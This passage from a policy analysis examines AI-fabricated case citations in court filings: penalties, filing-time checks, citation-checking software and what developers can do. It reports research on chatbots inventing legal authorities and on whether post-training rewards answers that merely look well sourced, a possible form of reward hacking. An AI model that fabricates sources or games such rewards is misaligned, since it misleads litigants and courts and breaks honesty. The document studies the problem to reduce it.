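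Time pressure and misplaced trust come up repeatedly as causes. Pfefferkorn describes lawyers with heavy caseloads, illnesses and family members to care for, who also have to rely on colleagues' work. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers said they hadn't checked because they lacked time. In many of the cases Pfefferkorn reviewed, the lawyer hadn't understood that AI tools can produce inaccurate results. Those lawyers had years of court experience but the same knowledge gap as a first-time litigant.

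Some lawyers trusted a tool because of who sold it. Vaquill AI found a named tool in 117 cases involving American lawyers, and roughly 30 to 40 of those involved a product marketed to lawyers. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, which Rodriguez describes, a lawyer defended citing a fake case by pointing out that it came from a well-known legal research company's AI service. The judge wrote that good faith was "no excuse" and fined the lawyer $3,500.

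*Johnson v. Dunn* shows that resources and rules don't always prevent errors either. The firm had a written AI policy and an AI committee. In breach of the policy, a partner added ChatGPT's citations to a colleague's draft without checking them. He later said it was the only time he had used ChatGPT for legal drafting. The colleague who signed the motions assumed a partner's additions were sound. Afterwards the firm checked 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other invented ones.

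How often someone appears in court is therefore only part of the explanation. Lawyers can apply a lesson in later filings, but they can still be rushed, trust the wrong tool, or never have heard the warning. Self-represented litigants face the same problems, with less time to learn and fewer people to ask, and giving a tenant a second case would not by itself fix those problems.

### Do penalised lawyers learn?

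Very few lawyers appear in the record more than once. Pfefferkorn found five, all from solo or small practices. Four had two cases each, and the fifth had four within 30 days. This could mean that penalties usually stop a lawyer from repeating the mistake, even though other lawyers keep making it for the first time.

Whether the scarcity of repeat cases shows that penalised lawyers have learned depends on how many errors courts catch. Suppose a penalised lawyer files 20 more unchecked AI drafts over the next year. If each carried a 15% chance of another penalty, as in the earlier example, the lawyer would almost certainly be penalised again, so the scarcity of repeat cases would be strong evidence of learning. If the chance were only 1%, the lawyer would have an 18% chance of a second penalty, and few repeat cases would appear even if nobody had learned.

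Pfefferkorn's data also stop too early to settle the matter. Most of the cases were from 2025, so most of these lawyers had only months to reoffend. And a second case isn't always a second offence after a penalty. The lawyer with four cases in 30 days may well have filed some of the later documents before any judge reacted to the first. A much better measure would be to trace the 225 American lawyers' cases dated 2023 to 2025 in Vaquill AI's count and see how many of the lawyers appear again.

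### The case for a tougher Rule 11

Rodriguez argues that the current Rule 11 makes punishment too uncertain, too slow and too mild, and proposes changes to address each weakness. The first change concerns the state of mind a judge must find. Even when the judge raises the matter, most federal appeals courts ask only whether the filer acted reasonably. But the Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require something close to contempt of court, and the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith.

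In 2023, Michael Cohen, a former lawyer, gave his own lawyer three fake cases. The lawyer assumed another attorney had found them and put them in a motion. The New York judge saw at most "extreme carelessness" and held that he could not impose a sanction. Rodriguez would apply the reasonableness test everywhere. Rodriguez would also have the rules committee explain that a reasonable check means confirming that each authority exists and supports the point, and reviewing the argument itself.

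The second change would remove the 21 days in which a filer can withdraw a challenged paper and escape sanctions, but only when the paper cites authorities that do not exist. Rodriguez gives the example of a lawyer who withdraws a fake citation when the opponent complains, suffers no consequence, and files another fake in the next brief. The opponent could instead go to the judge at once, with a sworn statement of the efforts to find the cases. A prompt withdrawal would no longer prevent a sanction, though the judge could take it into account.

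Finally, judges could order a filer to pay the opponent's fees without waiting for the opponent to ask. This is the change most likely to raise the expected penalty for lawyers. Suppose a lawyer values an hour at $300 and needs four hours to check a brief. At the same 30% and 50% odds as before, checking is worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds $8,000, which is more than any individual fine Rodriguez found. Fee awards like those in *Mattox* and *ByoPlanet* are well above that. The calculation leaves out embarrassment, lost clients and the risk to a licence, which many lawyers probably fear more than the fine.

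Clearer standards and routine fee awards seem likely to help with lawyers who know the risk but skip the check to save time. Rodriguez's evidence that the current rule fails is weaker, because it rests largely on the rising number of cases. The evidence on deterrence also suggests that raising the chance of being caught would do more than raising the penalty. Only ending the 21-day period directly addresses the chance of being caught, by giving opponents more reason to report what they find.

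The proposals are aimed at lawyers, but Rule 11 also covers self-represented litigants, for whom the effects could be worse. A uniform test of reasonableness would remove the protection that an honest layperson now has in New York when the judge raises the matter. The 21-day period also gives a one-shot player notice of the error while there is still time to fix it, which penalties usually don't. Congress or the rulemakers could keep that period for people without lawyers, or for anyone's first error.

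### What heavier penalties could cost

Artigliere, a retired judge, and Hamilton, a law professor, oppose the move towards harsher sanctions. They think judges should distinguish recklessness from honest mistakes and weigh the harm done, each person's fault, how quickly the filer put things right, and what deterrence requires. They fear that severe public penalties will discourage lawyers from using valuable technology. They also doubt that the number of reported cases is shocking, given that people make millions of filings a year. That last point is weaker than it sounds because the reported cases include only errors that someone caught.

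Artigliere and Hamilton write about lawyers, but the objection is stronger for people who can't afford a lawyer. Bloomberg Law notes that the World Justice Project ranks the United States 112th of 143 countries for accessible and affordable civil justice. For many people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is an incoherent filing or no filing at all. The Arizona court that penalised Kotchka also wrote that AI could be a great aid to self-represented litigants who check its output.

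Rule 11 also lets judges fine self-represented litigants for baseless legal arguments. Represented clients are exempt from these fines because their lawyers are responsible for the arguments. A $5,000 fine that a law firm can afford may exceed the value of a tenant's whole claim.

Rodriguez answers that citing fake cases was never zealous advocacy, so deterring it loses nothing of value. That is true of the citations, but people with sound claims who can't tell whether a draft is safe to file may give up rather than risk a penalty they can't afford.

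No study has measured how many people the penalties deter from filing. Self-represented filings kept rising as courts imposed more penalties, so any deterrent effect has not been large enough to reverse the trend. That may be because most self-represented people have never heard of the penalties, in which case the penalties aren't making them more careful either. Publicizing heavy fines more widely would make people more careful, but it would also scare some away from court. Those most likely to be scared off are cautious people who read court notices, and they would probably have checked their citations anyway. Publicity would be less likely to deter them if it explained how to check a citation and said that a prompt correction would bring no fine.

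## Would checks at filing work better than penalties afterwards?

A penalty can change what people file only after they hear of it, which is usually too late for a one-shot player. A front-end rule, which filers must meet before or when they file, applies to their first document. If a court's filing system looked up every citation and asked the filer about any it couldn't find, a tenant with a single eviction case would learn of an invented citation in time to remove it. This would work even if the tenant had never heard of anyone being fined and didn't suspect that chatbots make things up.

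Most of the rules that courts have adopted for filings warn filers about AI, or require them to disclose that they used it or certify that their citations are real. These rules work only if the filer has some reason to doubt the draft. Much stronger rules would require filers to supply each case they cite, or have software look it up, so that a check happens whatever the filer believes.

### Warnings on websites and forms

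Liu and colleagues recommend that courts expand the guides they already publish for self-represented litigants to cover the risks of using AI and how to verify a citation. This costs little, and because filers only have to read the warning, it can't shut anyone out of court.

Warning people while they are drafting is difficult. Printing a warning on court forms would miss many of those who need it, since Cohen-Sasson found a much larger rise in AI-style prose among complaints that didn't use a standard form. A notice on the electronic filing page would reach more of them, but by then they have finished the document and want to submit it.

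New York's model rule on AI in court papers is largely a warning. Part 161 of the state's court rules, which took effect on 1 June 2026, lets each judge decide whether to adopt it. Under the text published by the New York State Unified Court System (2026), anyone who uses an AI tool to prepare a court paper "is expected to understand that tool's capabilities and limitations". The rule includes a warning that such tools can produce fictitious citations, and it requires users to "carefully review" the paper and "independently ensure" that it contains no invented material.

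A self-represented litigant will see this only if the judge has adopted it and the litigant reads that judge's rules. It also adds little to the law. Pospis Law's *New York Courts’ New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* reproduces a passage stating that a signature already certifies that a paper contains no frivolous legal argument.

*From Process to Evidence* makes the more basic objection that nobody has the evidence needed to understand these tools' limits. Studies have measured how often particular tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how easily a reader would notice them. New York's policy for judges and court staff treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research, yet the state asks a tenant to judge such a tool.

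### Disclosure of AI use

A disclosure rule requires filers to tell the court when AI helped prepare a document. The Canadian Federal Court requires such a declaration, according to Macintosh Zheng. Some New York judges had stricter versions before the statewide rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes one by Justice Peter Weinmann, who required filers to name the program, identify the parts of the document it had produced, and certify that those parts were accurate.

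A declaration that AI was used gives the judge and the opponent a reason to look more closely. But as Macintosh Zheng puts it, "Disclosure is not verification," and the court still has to find out whether the cases exist.

Disclosure is also a poor way to choose which documents to check. The sample mentioned earlier suggests that about 18% of federal complaints now contain AI-generated text. If every filer disclosed this honestly, a disclosure rule would flag all of those complaints, including many whose authors had checked every line. Careful people are probably the most likely to disclose. Others may fail to do so because they never read the rule or don't realise that the tool they used counts as AI.

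Invented cases have continued to reach the Federal Court. In October 2025, one of its associate judges ordered a lawyer to pay costs personally for citing two AI-generated cases. Across Canada, Macintosh Zheng found 7 decisions about fictitious citations in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. These counts have the same weakness as the American ones. Macintosh Zheng also doesn't report how many filers had made a declaration, so the figures can't show whether people ignored the rule or followed it and still filed fake cases.

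Some American courts are moving away from requiring disclosure of AI use. New York's statewide rule does not require it, according to a notice from the New York State Unified Court System. Florida's Supreme Court replaced local courts' orders on disclosing AI use with a single certificate.

### Certificates that the citations are real

Ontario requires parties to certify that every case cited in a factum (a written legal argument) is "authentic". Macintosh Zheng objects that a self-represented litigant who doesn't know that AI can invent cases will sign in good faith, and the fake citation will get through.

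The newer American certificates apply whether or not the filer used AI, but differ in what they require. Under the Florida Supreme Court's rule, in force since 15 June 2026, everyone who signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) proposed that anyone signing a filing represent that they have "verified its accuracy, including that the legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". The Texas court took comments until 1 September and expected the rule to take effect on 1 October, possibly with changes. Both texts cover people without lawyers.

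In both states, the signer makes other parts of the same certificate only "to the best of" their knowledge, but the part about citations has no such limit. So someone whose reasonable check missed an error has still made a false representation. Omitting the limit could be a mistake, because Shavell's analysis suggested that people with few assets have more reason to take care under a rule that excuses anyone who made a reasonable check.

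Texas would soften the effect by requiring judges to presume good faith and keep sanctions proportionate. Before striking out a filing or dismissing a case, a judge would have to try a lesser sanction or explain why one wouldn't be enough.

A similar proposal is before the federal rulemakers. The day after Florida's decision, Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge there, asked the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules to add a fifth certification to Rule 11, that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited" (*Rules Suggestion*, 2026). Unlike Florida's version, hers would have filers certify only what they believe after a reasonable inquiry, because Rule 11 already qualifies its certifications that way. One of her aims was to prevent more standing orders by individual judges.

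Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI* described the proposal as pending, and The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations* reported that the committee was expected to consider it in October 2026. Any change is some way off. The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments* (2026), open for comment until February 2027, covers four civil rules but not Rule 11.

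Sawicki (2026), in *Conn. Court Rule Would Make Lawyers Verify All AI Citations*, reported a Connecticut proposal that went further, under which lawyers and self-represented litigants could lose their case over AI citation errors. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit proposed that filers certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had reviewed everything it produced. An article in The Texas Lawbook objected that the certificate was largely redundant and could lead to side disputes, the same complaint critics made about mandatory Rule 11 sanctions. The court dropped the proposal, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*.

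The argument that judges' AI orders are redundant is strong. An article in the National Law Review points out that a signature under Rule 11 already certifies the legal basis of a filing, and that bad filings multiplied while judges were issuing the orders. The increase is weak evidence because so many other things changed, but the point about Rule 11 is hard to answer. Peter LoDuca signed the brief in *Mata* under that rule without reading any of the cases.

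Badly worded certificates can also be impossible for laypeople to sign honestly. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI, describes one used by a judge at the Federal Trade Commission. Both lawyers and self-represented litigants must certify that "human attorneys or paralegals" have checked any AI-drafted text, but a person without a lawyer usually has neither. A local rule published by Texas Courts requires filers to swear, under penalty of perjury, that the document contains "no misstatements of law", which many lawyers would hesitate to do.

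Requiring filers to certify that they have checked their citations may work better with lawyers, who mostly know how to do the check and sometimes skip it to save time. A certificate also makes it harder for anyone to plead ignorance later. That helps a judge justify a penalty, but a penalty comes too late to improve the filings of someone who has nothing left to file.

### Links and copies

A link requirement makes the filer find each case. Someone who believes that *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* is real still has to look for it, and will discover that it isn't there. Unlike a certificate, the rule therefore works even on people who trust their chatbot completely.

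Law professor Oliver Roberts has proposed requiring lawyers to hyperlink the authorities they cite in filings. Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases* reports that Stefanie Lindquist, dean of Washington University's law school, supports the idea because judges and opponents could check authorities quickly. Tyler Maulsby, a legal ethics specialist in New York, doubts that it would stop fake cases and worries that it would burden overworked lawyers.

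Maulsby's first doubt has some basis, since a chatbot that invents a case can also invent a web address. A filer who pasted in the links without opening them would technically have complied. Even so, a dead link is a much less serious problem than an undetected fake case, because the judge, the opponent or a simple program can discover it in seconds. A link that leads to the wrong case is harder to catch, and one that leads to a real case doesn't show that the case supports the argument.

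Courts could instead require a copy of each decision. *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* (Walter, 2026) proposes that filers submit the cases they cite and that the court check them automatically on submission. The full text would also make quotations easier to check. But copies are no safer than links unless they come from a recognised source. When Judge Castel ordered the lawyers in *Mata* to produce the decisions, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

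Both requirements are more work for people without a research subscription. A lawyer can generate links or download cases in bulk, while a self-represented litigant may have to search for cases one at a time and will fail to find some real ones.

### How well can software check a citation?

The most detailed test comes from Liu and colleagues, who built LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 short excerpts. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT could have contaminated them, and inserted errors into half of the excerpts. The other 300 came from an earlier dataset in which language models had stated what a case decided, and the team checked each one by hand.

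The benchmark covers five types of error. The table shows how many of each it contains and how many GPT-5 caught in the test portion when it worked as an agent, able to run searches and read opinions before answering.

| Type of error | What is wrong | Number in benchmark | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | No case has this reference | 158 | 100% |
| Mismatched name | The name and the reference belong to different cases | 189 | 100% |
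| Wrong page | The case is real but the cited page is wrong | 177 | 52.8% |
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the case | 167 | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented content | The case does not support the point | 416 | 83.2% |

The perfect score on nonexistent citations is less impressive than it looks, because Liu and colleagues made these citations by inventing series of law reports, whereas a chatbot usually picks a real series and a plausible page. The citations with mismatched names are more like chatbots' errors. The fake *Varghese* citation, for example, used another case's reference. GPT-5 caught all the mismatched names too, so software seems able to detect the kind of error that has embarrassed the most lawyers.

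Every model had trouble with wrong page numbers, mainly because free databases often lack the official ones. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

The GPT-5 agent caught 84.4% of errors across all five types (its recall), but only 40.8% of its flags were right (its precision). Without search, its recall was only 58.2%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the newer Opus 4.8 model, caught fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were right.

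The GPT-5 agent also ran out of steps in 29.5% of cases. Liu and colleagues allowed it 30 steps per excerpt, and the median excerpt had just two citations. It often repeated searches that had already failed. Real briefs are far longer, and the longest one the team collected had more than 1,000 citations. A court would probably do better to have an ordinary program look up every reference and use the AI agent only for the ones that fail.

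Demir's October 2026 experiment tested later models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, on a narrower version of the hardest job, telling whether a case stands for a given point. It also tested "decision models", which choose from a list of options and give a probability for each instead of writing text. These cost less than six cents per 1,000 questions.

The most cautious of them, Jev, still chose a wrong holding in 30% of the passages where the right one was missing. It also answered "none of these" in 26% of the passages where the right one was present. All the ordinary models made that second mistake less than 8% of the time, but they accepted more wrong holdings. Demir halved the number of wrong citations by accepting Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, but more passages then needed human review.

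Choosing from a list is a different task from checking a brief, and stronger models would probably do better on both tests. For now, the evidence supports using software to detect citations to cases that don't exist, but is much weaker for using it to decide whether a real case supports an argument. Many of the entries in Charlotin's database involve real cases cited for arguments they don't support.

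### Why most flags would be wrong

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are false. The share is probably far smaller in real filings, most of which come from lawyers, so a checker looks much better in the benchmark than it would in a court.

Suppose filers submit 10,000 citations, of which 100 (1%) are false. A checker catches 84 of the false citations and wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,900, which is 297. The court gets 381 flags, and only 22% of them are right. If 500 of the citations were false, about 60% of the same checker's flags would be right. The 1% rate is an assumption, since nobody has measured the true one.

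The 3% rate is also an assumption, and an optimistic one. If every flag in the benchmark concerned a different citation, Claude Code wrongly flagged about 6% of correct citations and GPT-5 about 40%. Those rates are rough and probably too high, because one citation can be flagged separately for its page, quotation and holding. The table applies them to the same 10,000 citations. The last row is for a simple program that flags any case missing from CourtListener, the Free Law Project's free database of American court opinions, on the assumption that all 100 false citations are to cases that don't exist.

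| Checker | False citations caught | Correct citations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed checker (3% wrongly flagged) | 84 | 297 | 22% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63 | about 630 | about 9% |
| GPT-5 agent | 84 | about 4,000 | about 2% |
| Simple CourtListener lookup | 100 | about 1,000 | about 9% |

A checker can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. At ten minutes per lookup, resolving the 381 flags from the assumed checker would take about 64 hours, while checking all 10,000 citations by hand would take nearly 1,700. The checker produces about 3.5 false alarms for every false citation it catches, so it is worth using if a false citation that reaches the judge does more than 3.5 times as much harm as an unnecessary lookup. Demir knows of no measurement of that ratio for legal research, but it must be far higher than 3.5 when a fake case leads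 to a hearing, a sanctions order and hours of wasted work by the opponent.

A low share does rule out treating a flag as proof. If the checker has a 3% chance of wrongly flagging each correct citation, independently of the others, a brief with 20 correct citations has a 46% chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) of getting at least one flag. A court that automatically rejected every flagged brief would turn away nearly half of such briefs.

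Some flags will identify real citation errors that were made by people rather than AI. While checking the GPT-5 agent's apparent mistakes, Liu and colleagues found more than ten genuine errors that lawyers had made before ChatGPT existed, such as "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin*. These errors need correcting, but nobody should face a sanctions hearing over them.

### Free access to case law

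Many false alarms come from gaps in the databases rather than from the models. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 citations from briefs written before ChatGPT and could not find 2,854 of them (about 10%) in CourtListener. Most of the missing citations used reference numbers from the commercial services Westlaw and Lexis.

A weak checker tends to flag a case as fake when it can't find it. The test portion of the benchmark included 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, partly because it looked for other evidence, such as opinions that cited the same case. A better model can search more thoroughly, but it still can't read an opinion that is available only behind a paywall.

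American court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service holds them all. The federal courts' system charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial services routinely charge up to $100 per search. A self-represented litigant can therefore check every citation carefully and still be unable to confirm a genuine one.

Canada has a much better arrangement because CanLII, a non-profit service run for the country's law societies, gives free access to judgments from every Canadian court. Its coverage is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. An Ontario tribunal has said that finding out whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". For most recent cases, a Canadian filing system could treat a failed lookup as a serious warning sign, whereas an American system that relied on free data could not.

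But Canada also shows that free access is not enough. Macintosh Zheng found at least 211 fictitious cases in Canadian decisions, most of which involved self-represented litigants. They could have searched CanLII for free. Presumably they didn't know they needed to, as Macintosh Zheng suggests, or they had no time. Free case law makes checking possible, but a rule would still have to trigger the search.

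### Who should resolve a flag?

It is usually best to ask the filer first, because they can correct the document before anyone else spends time on it. The filing page could flag any citation to a case the system couldn't find, and let the filer correct it, attach a copy from a recognised source, or explain where it came from. A person who had trusted a chatbot would then learn about the error privately and without a fine. Like the automatic payments in the British credit card study, this check wouldn't depend on anyone's memory.

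Lawyers with a research subscription could clear most false alarms in a minute or two. People without one would sometimes get stuck, so the court would need a fallback, such as accepting the document with the flag attached and having a clerk look up the case using the court's subscription. Clerks would have 381 flags to check per 10,000 citations, or fewer if filers had already resolved some. That seems manageable for a large court, though perhaps not for a small one. Currently, the opponent or the judge's staff have to find the errors without any flags.

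The system should accept a document even if it flags a citation. Many claims expire on a fixed date, as Avianca argued Mata's had, so a false alarm that stopped someone from filing on the last day could lose them a sound case. A court can avoid this by recording the document as filed and giving the person a week or two to fix the citations, much as Rule 11 allows 21 days to withdraw a filing. In the meantime, judges could disregard an unresolved citation and still consider the rest of the argument.

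A check built into an electronic filing system would also miss people who file on paper. Federal rulemakers are working on part of this problem for other reasons. The Judicial Conference of the United States (2026) reports that its rules committee agreed to publish proposed amendments on electronic filing by self-represented litigants. Until more of these litigants file electronically, courts would have to scan paper documents before running the check. That is slower, but the check could still happen before the opponent has to respond.

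Passing the check could falsely reassure litigants like those in *Jarrus*, who cited real cases but described them wrongly. *From Process to Evidence* also distinguishes errors that appear in a document from omissions. If a chatbot leaves out the one decision that settles the case, checking the document's citations won't reveal the omission. The message on the screen should therefore state that the system confirmed only that the cases exist, and that the filer still has to read them.

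## Can AI developers prevent these errors, and would liability make them?

A court's filing system can check a citation only when somebody tries to file it, but the company that trained the chatbot could catch the error earlier, while the user is still drafting. The developer is also involved every time a tenant uses the chatbot, even if each tenant uses it for only one eviction case. If its engineers find that the model invents cases when people ask for an appeal brief, one change protects every later user, including those who don't know that courts can sanction people for citing invented cases.

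This makes the developer the closest match here to Galanter's repeat player. It has little at stake in any one conversation, expects many similar ones, and has the money and staff to plan ahead. When an error gets a tenant penalised, the developer could apply the lesson the next day, even if the tenant never needs it again.

The argument only works for developers that run their own models. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Those developers don't see the conversations and can't correct copies that people already have.

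### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later proposed an easier test for judges. A judge would ask which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them and act on the result, instead of working out how much care was worth taking.

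In the earlier example, checking a draft cost $120 and the chance of an error was 30%. Suppose an error costs the opponent and the court $500, and the developer can spend $5 per document to look up every citation and link it to the case. That removes the fake cases and leaves a 10% chance of some subtler error. With the links, a user needs one hour to read the cases instead of four to find and read them. These numbers are invented too.

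| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of an error | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 30% | $150 | $150 |
| User only | $120 | 5% | $25 | $145 |
| Developer only | $5 | 10% | $50 | $55 |
| Both | $35 | 2% | $10 | $45 |

If only one party takes care, it should be the developer. The total then falls from $150 to $55 even if no user ever learns to check anything, which is the main advantage of this approach when so many users are one-shot players.

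The total is lowest when both take care, and whether they do depends on the liability rule. Shavell compared the main rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell's model has an injurer and a victim. Here, a developer and a user together harm an opponent who can do little to prevent it, but the same reasoning applies.

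If the developer is strictly liable for everything, it will spend the $5, but the user, who faces no liability, has no incentive to spend an hour reading cases. The total is then $55. If the developer is liable only for negligence, it spends the $5 to avoid liability, and the user is responsible for any remaining harm. Reading the cases costs the user $30 and saves $40, so the total falls to $45. Strict liability with an exception for careless users gives the same result.

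The last two rules reach $45 only if the user knows that errors remain. A tenant who trusts the chatbot completely will skip the reading under any of the three rules, but that mistake costs much less once the developer has removed the fake cases.

### Why models guess

All of this assumes that developers can remove most fake cases cheaply. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, most of them researchers at OpenAI, examines where such errors come from. It compares writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. A model that often fails at the easier task will also write false statements. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the page on which a particular case begins, so a model can't work them out if they rarely appeared in its training data.

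A model could still answer "I don't know", but the usual scoring rewards guessing, as the first section explained. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks so that wrong answers lose points and the instructions state the penalty. Adding a few hallucination tests would do little if all the other benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that fits this account. Fan and colleagues asked models about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to decline to answer about the invented items and struggled more with the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually learned a little about an obscure item, so a guess has some chance of being right. Many court decisions are similarly obscure.

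Fabrication also depends on what the user asks for. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open-weight models. Some were raw text predictors, and others had been through post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% afterwards. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the raw ones, and the effect differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. Similarly, in *Mata*, ChatGPT cited nothing until Schwartz asked for cases.

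Naboulsi suspected that training rewards answers that look well sourced. A simple model that scored answers only on surface features of their citations, not on whether the sources existed, rated the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations. But fabrication did not increase most where Naboulsi predicted, and the models may simply have been following instructions. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". The models tested were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

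### Training a model to decline

A developer can train a model to decline more often, but it will then decline some questions it could have answered. Demir trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 examples of the test described earlier, in which the right holding is sometimes missing from the list. Before training, the model chose a wrong holding in 21.8% of the passages where the right one was missing, and answered "none of these" in 58.1% of the passages where the right one was there. After about 90 minutes of training on the correct answers, it chose a wrong holding in 38.1% of the first group and answered "none of these" in 7.2% of the second. The model had become much better at telling the two situations apart, but also more likely to choose a holding in either one.

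Getting wrong citations close to zero required a lot of human review. Demir calculated the best way to combine two models if a wrong citation counts ten times as much as an unnecessary review. For most pairs, this meant sending more than half of the items to a person, which cut wrong citations to about 2% or less. Self-represented litigants, unlike law firms, have nobody to send them to.

Demir thinks the lawyer or firm using a tool, not the vendor, should decide how cautious it is. That makes sense for professionals, but a tenant won't know there is a setting to change, so in practice the tenant gets the developer's default.

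Making models reason longer before they answer does not reliably prevent these errors. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining questions they should not answer. Fan and colleagues found the opposite for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which declined more often when it reasoned first.

### Do newer models still invent cases?

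The best evidence on American case law is still the experiment by Liu and colleagues on eight generations of ChatGPT models. The rate of false citations fell from about 25% to 1.23%, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The researchers took real filings that contained fake citations, worked out what the filers might have asked for, and wrote 92 prompts from these requests. One is a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation to deny a fee waiver. It includes details of the plaintiff's finances and the instruction "Cite relevant cases to support the objection".

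Newer models also put more citations in each document. At GPT-5.1's rate, a document with 15 citations would average about one false citation. The GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases and made the fewest errors, so citing more obscure cases doesn't explain why the error rate went back up.

Liu and colleagues probably tested the models with web search off. They refer to the models by the names of dated versions that OpenAI supplies to programmers, such as "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13", and those versions search the web only if the programmer turns the feature on. All eight were the default models in the free version of ChatGPT at the time, so they are the right ones for studying self-represented litigants. But someone whose chatbot searched the web would probably have received fewer fake cases.

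Models released in 2026 do far better on a related task. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models 500 questions based on Thai court decisions and checked whether every section of law they cited exists. Answering from memory, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157 citations, and the newer Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. At the other end of the range, NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53% of its citations.

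Inventing a statute section is harder than inventing a case because sections are numbered in order, so even a careless guess will often match a real one. The volume and page numbers of court decisions follow no such pattern. The Thai results therefore don't show that these models would never invent an American case, and there seems to be no published count for them like the one by Liu and colleagues. The Thai results do show that a model can produce thousands of legal citations from memory, nearly all of which exist.

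Choosing the right law remains harder. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also compared the sections each model cited with those the court relied on, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and extra sections. Even with a search tool, the commercial models scored only 0.46 to 0.66. Some of the extra sections were relevant law that the court hadn't needed, so the low scores overstate the problem. Still, as fake cases become rarer, a larger share of the remaining errors will probably involve real authorities that don't fit the argument.

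### Searching, linking and warning

A developer can also have the model look up its sources. In the Thai test, all 13 commercial models invented no sections, or almost none, once they had a search tool. Several small open-weight models had the same tool but never used it. During its extra legal training, one of these, OpenThai 2.0 Legal, had lost the tendency to search, and it invented 19.4% of the sections it cited. A developer therefore has to make sure the search happens, for example by having ordinary software run it.

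Fan and colleagues measured how search affects the reliability of cited claims more generally. They held three-turn conversations with each model, asked it to cite a source for every factual claim, and checked both that the source existed and that it supported the claim. The table shows the share of claims that failed. Only the research questions have separate figures for the two kinds of failure.

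| What failed | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions: either kind of failure | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions: source wrong or nonexistent | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Research questions: source doesn't support the claim | 73.8% | 51.6% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search cut false sources by more than three-quarters for both models, but far more of the claims still lacked support. On legal questions, search helped only one of the models. These models date from late 2025, and the legal questions came largely from bar exams and similar sources, not from people drafting court papers. The rates also can't be compared with those of Liu and colleagues, who didn't count real cases that fail to support the argument.

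Products designed for lawyers show the same partial improvement. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, described a 2024 test in which legal research tools connected to case databases made fewer errors than GPT-4 but still hallucinated. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a trial with 127 law students. Those who used Vincent AI, a tool of this kind, had about the same hallucination rate as students who used no AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without a database wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations.

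A chatbot that searches can link to each case it finds, so a user can read the case with one click. Ordinary software can then remove or flag any citation that has no match. As with court-run checkers, gaps in the free databases would cause false alarms, so the chatbot should tell the user that it could not find a case, not that the case is fake. Checking citations early in the conversation also helps. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer came up again later.

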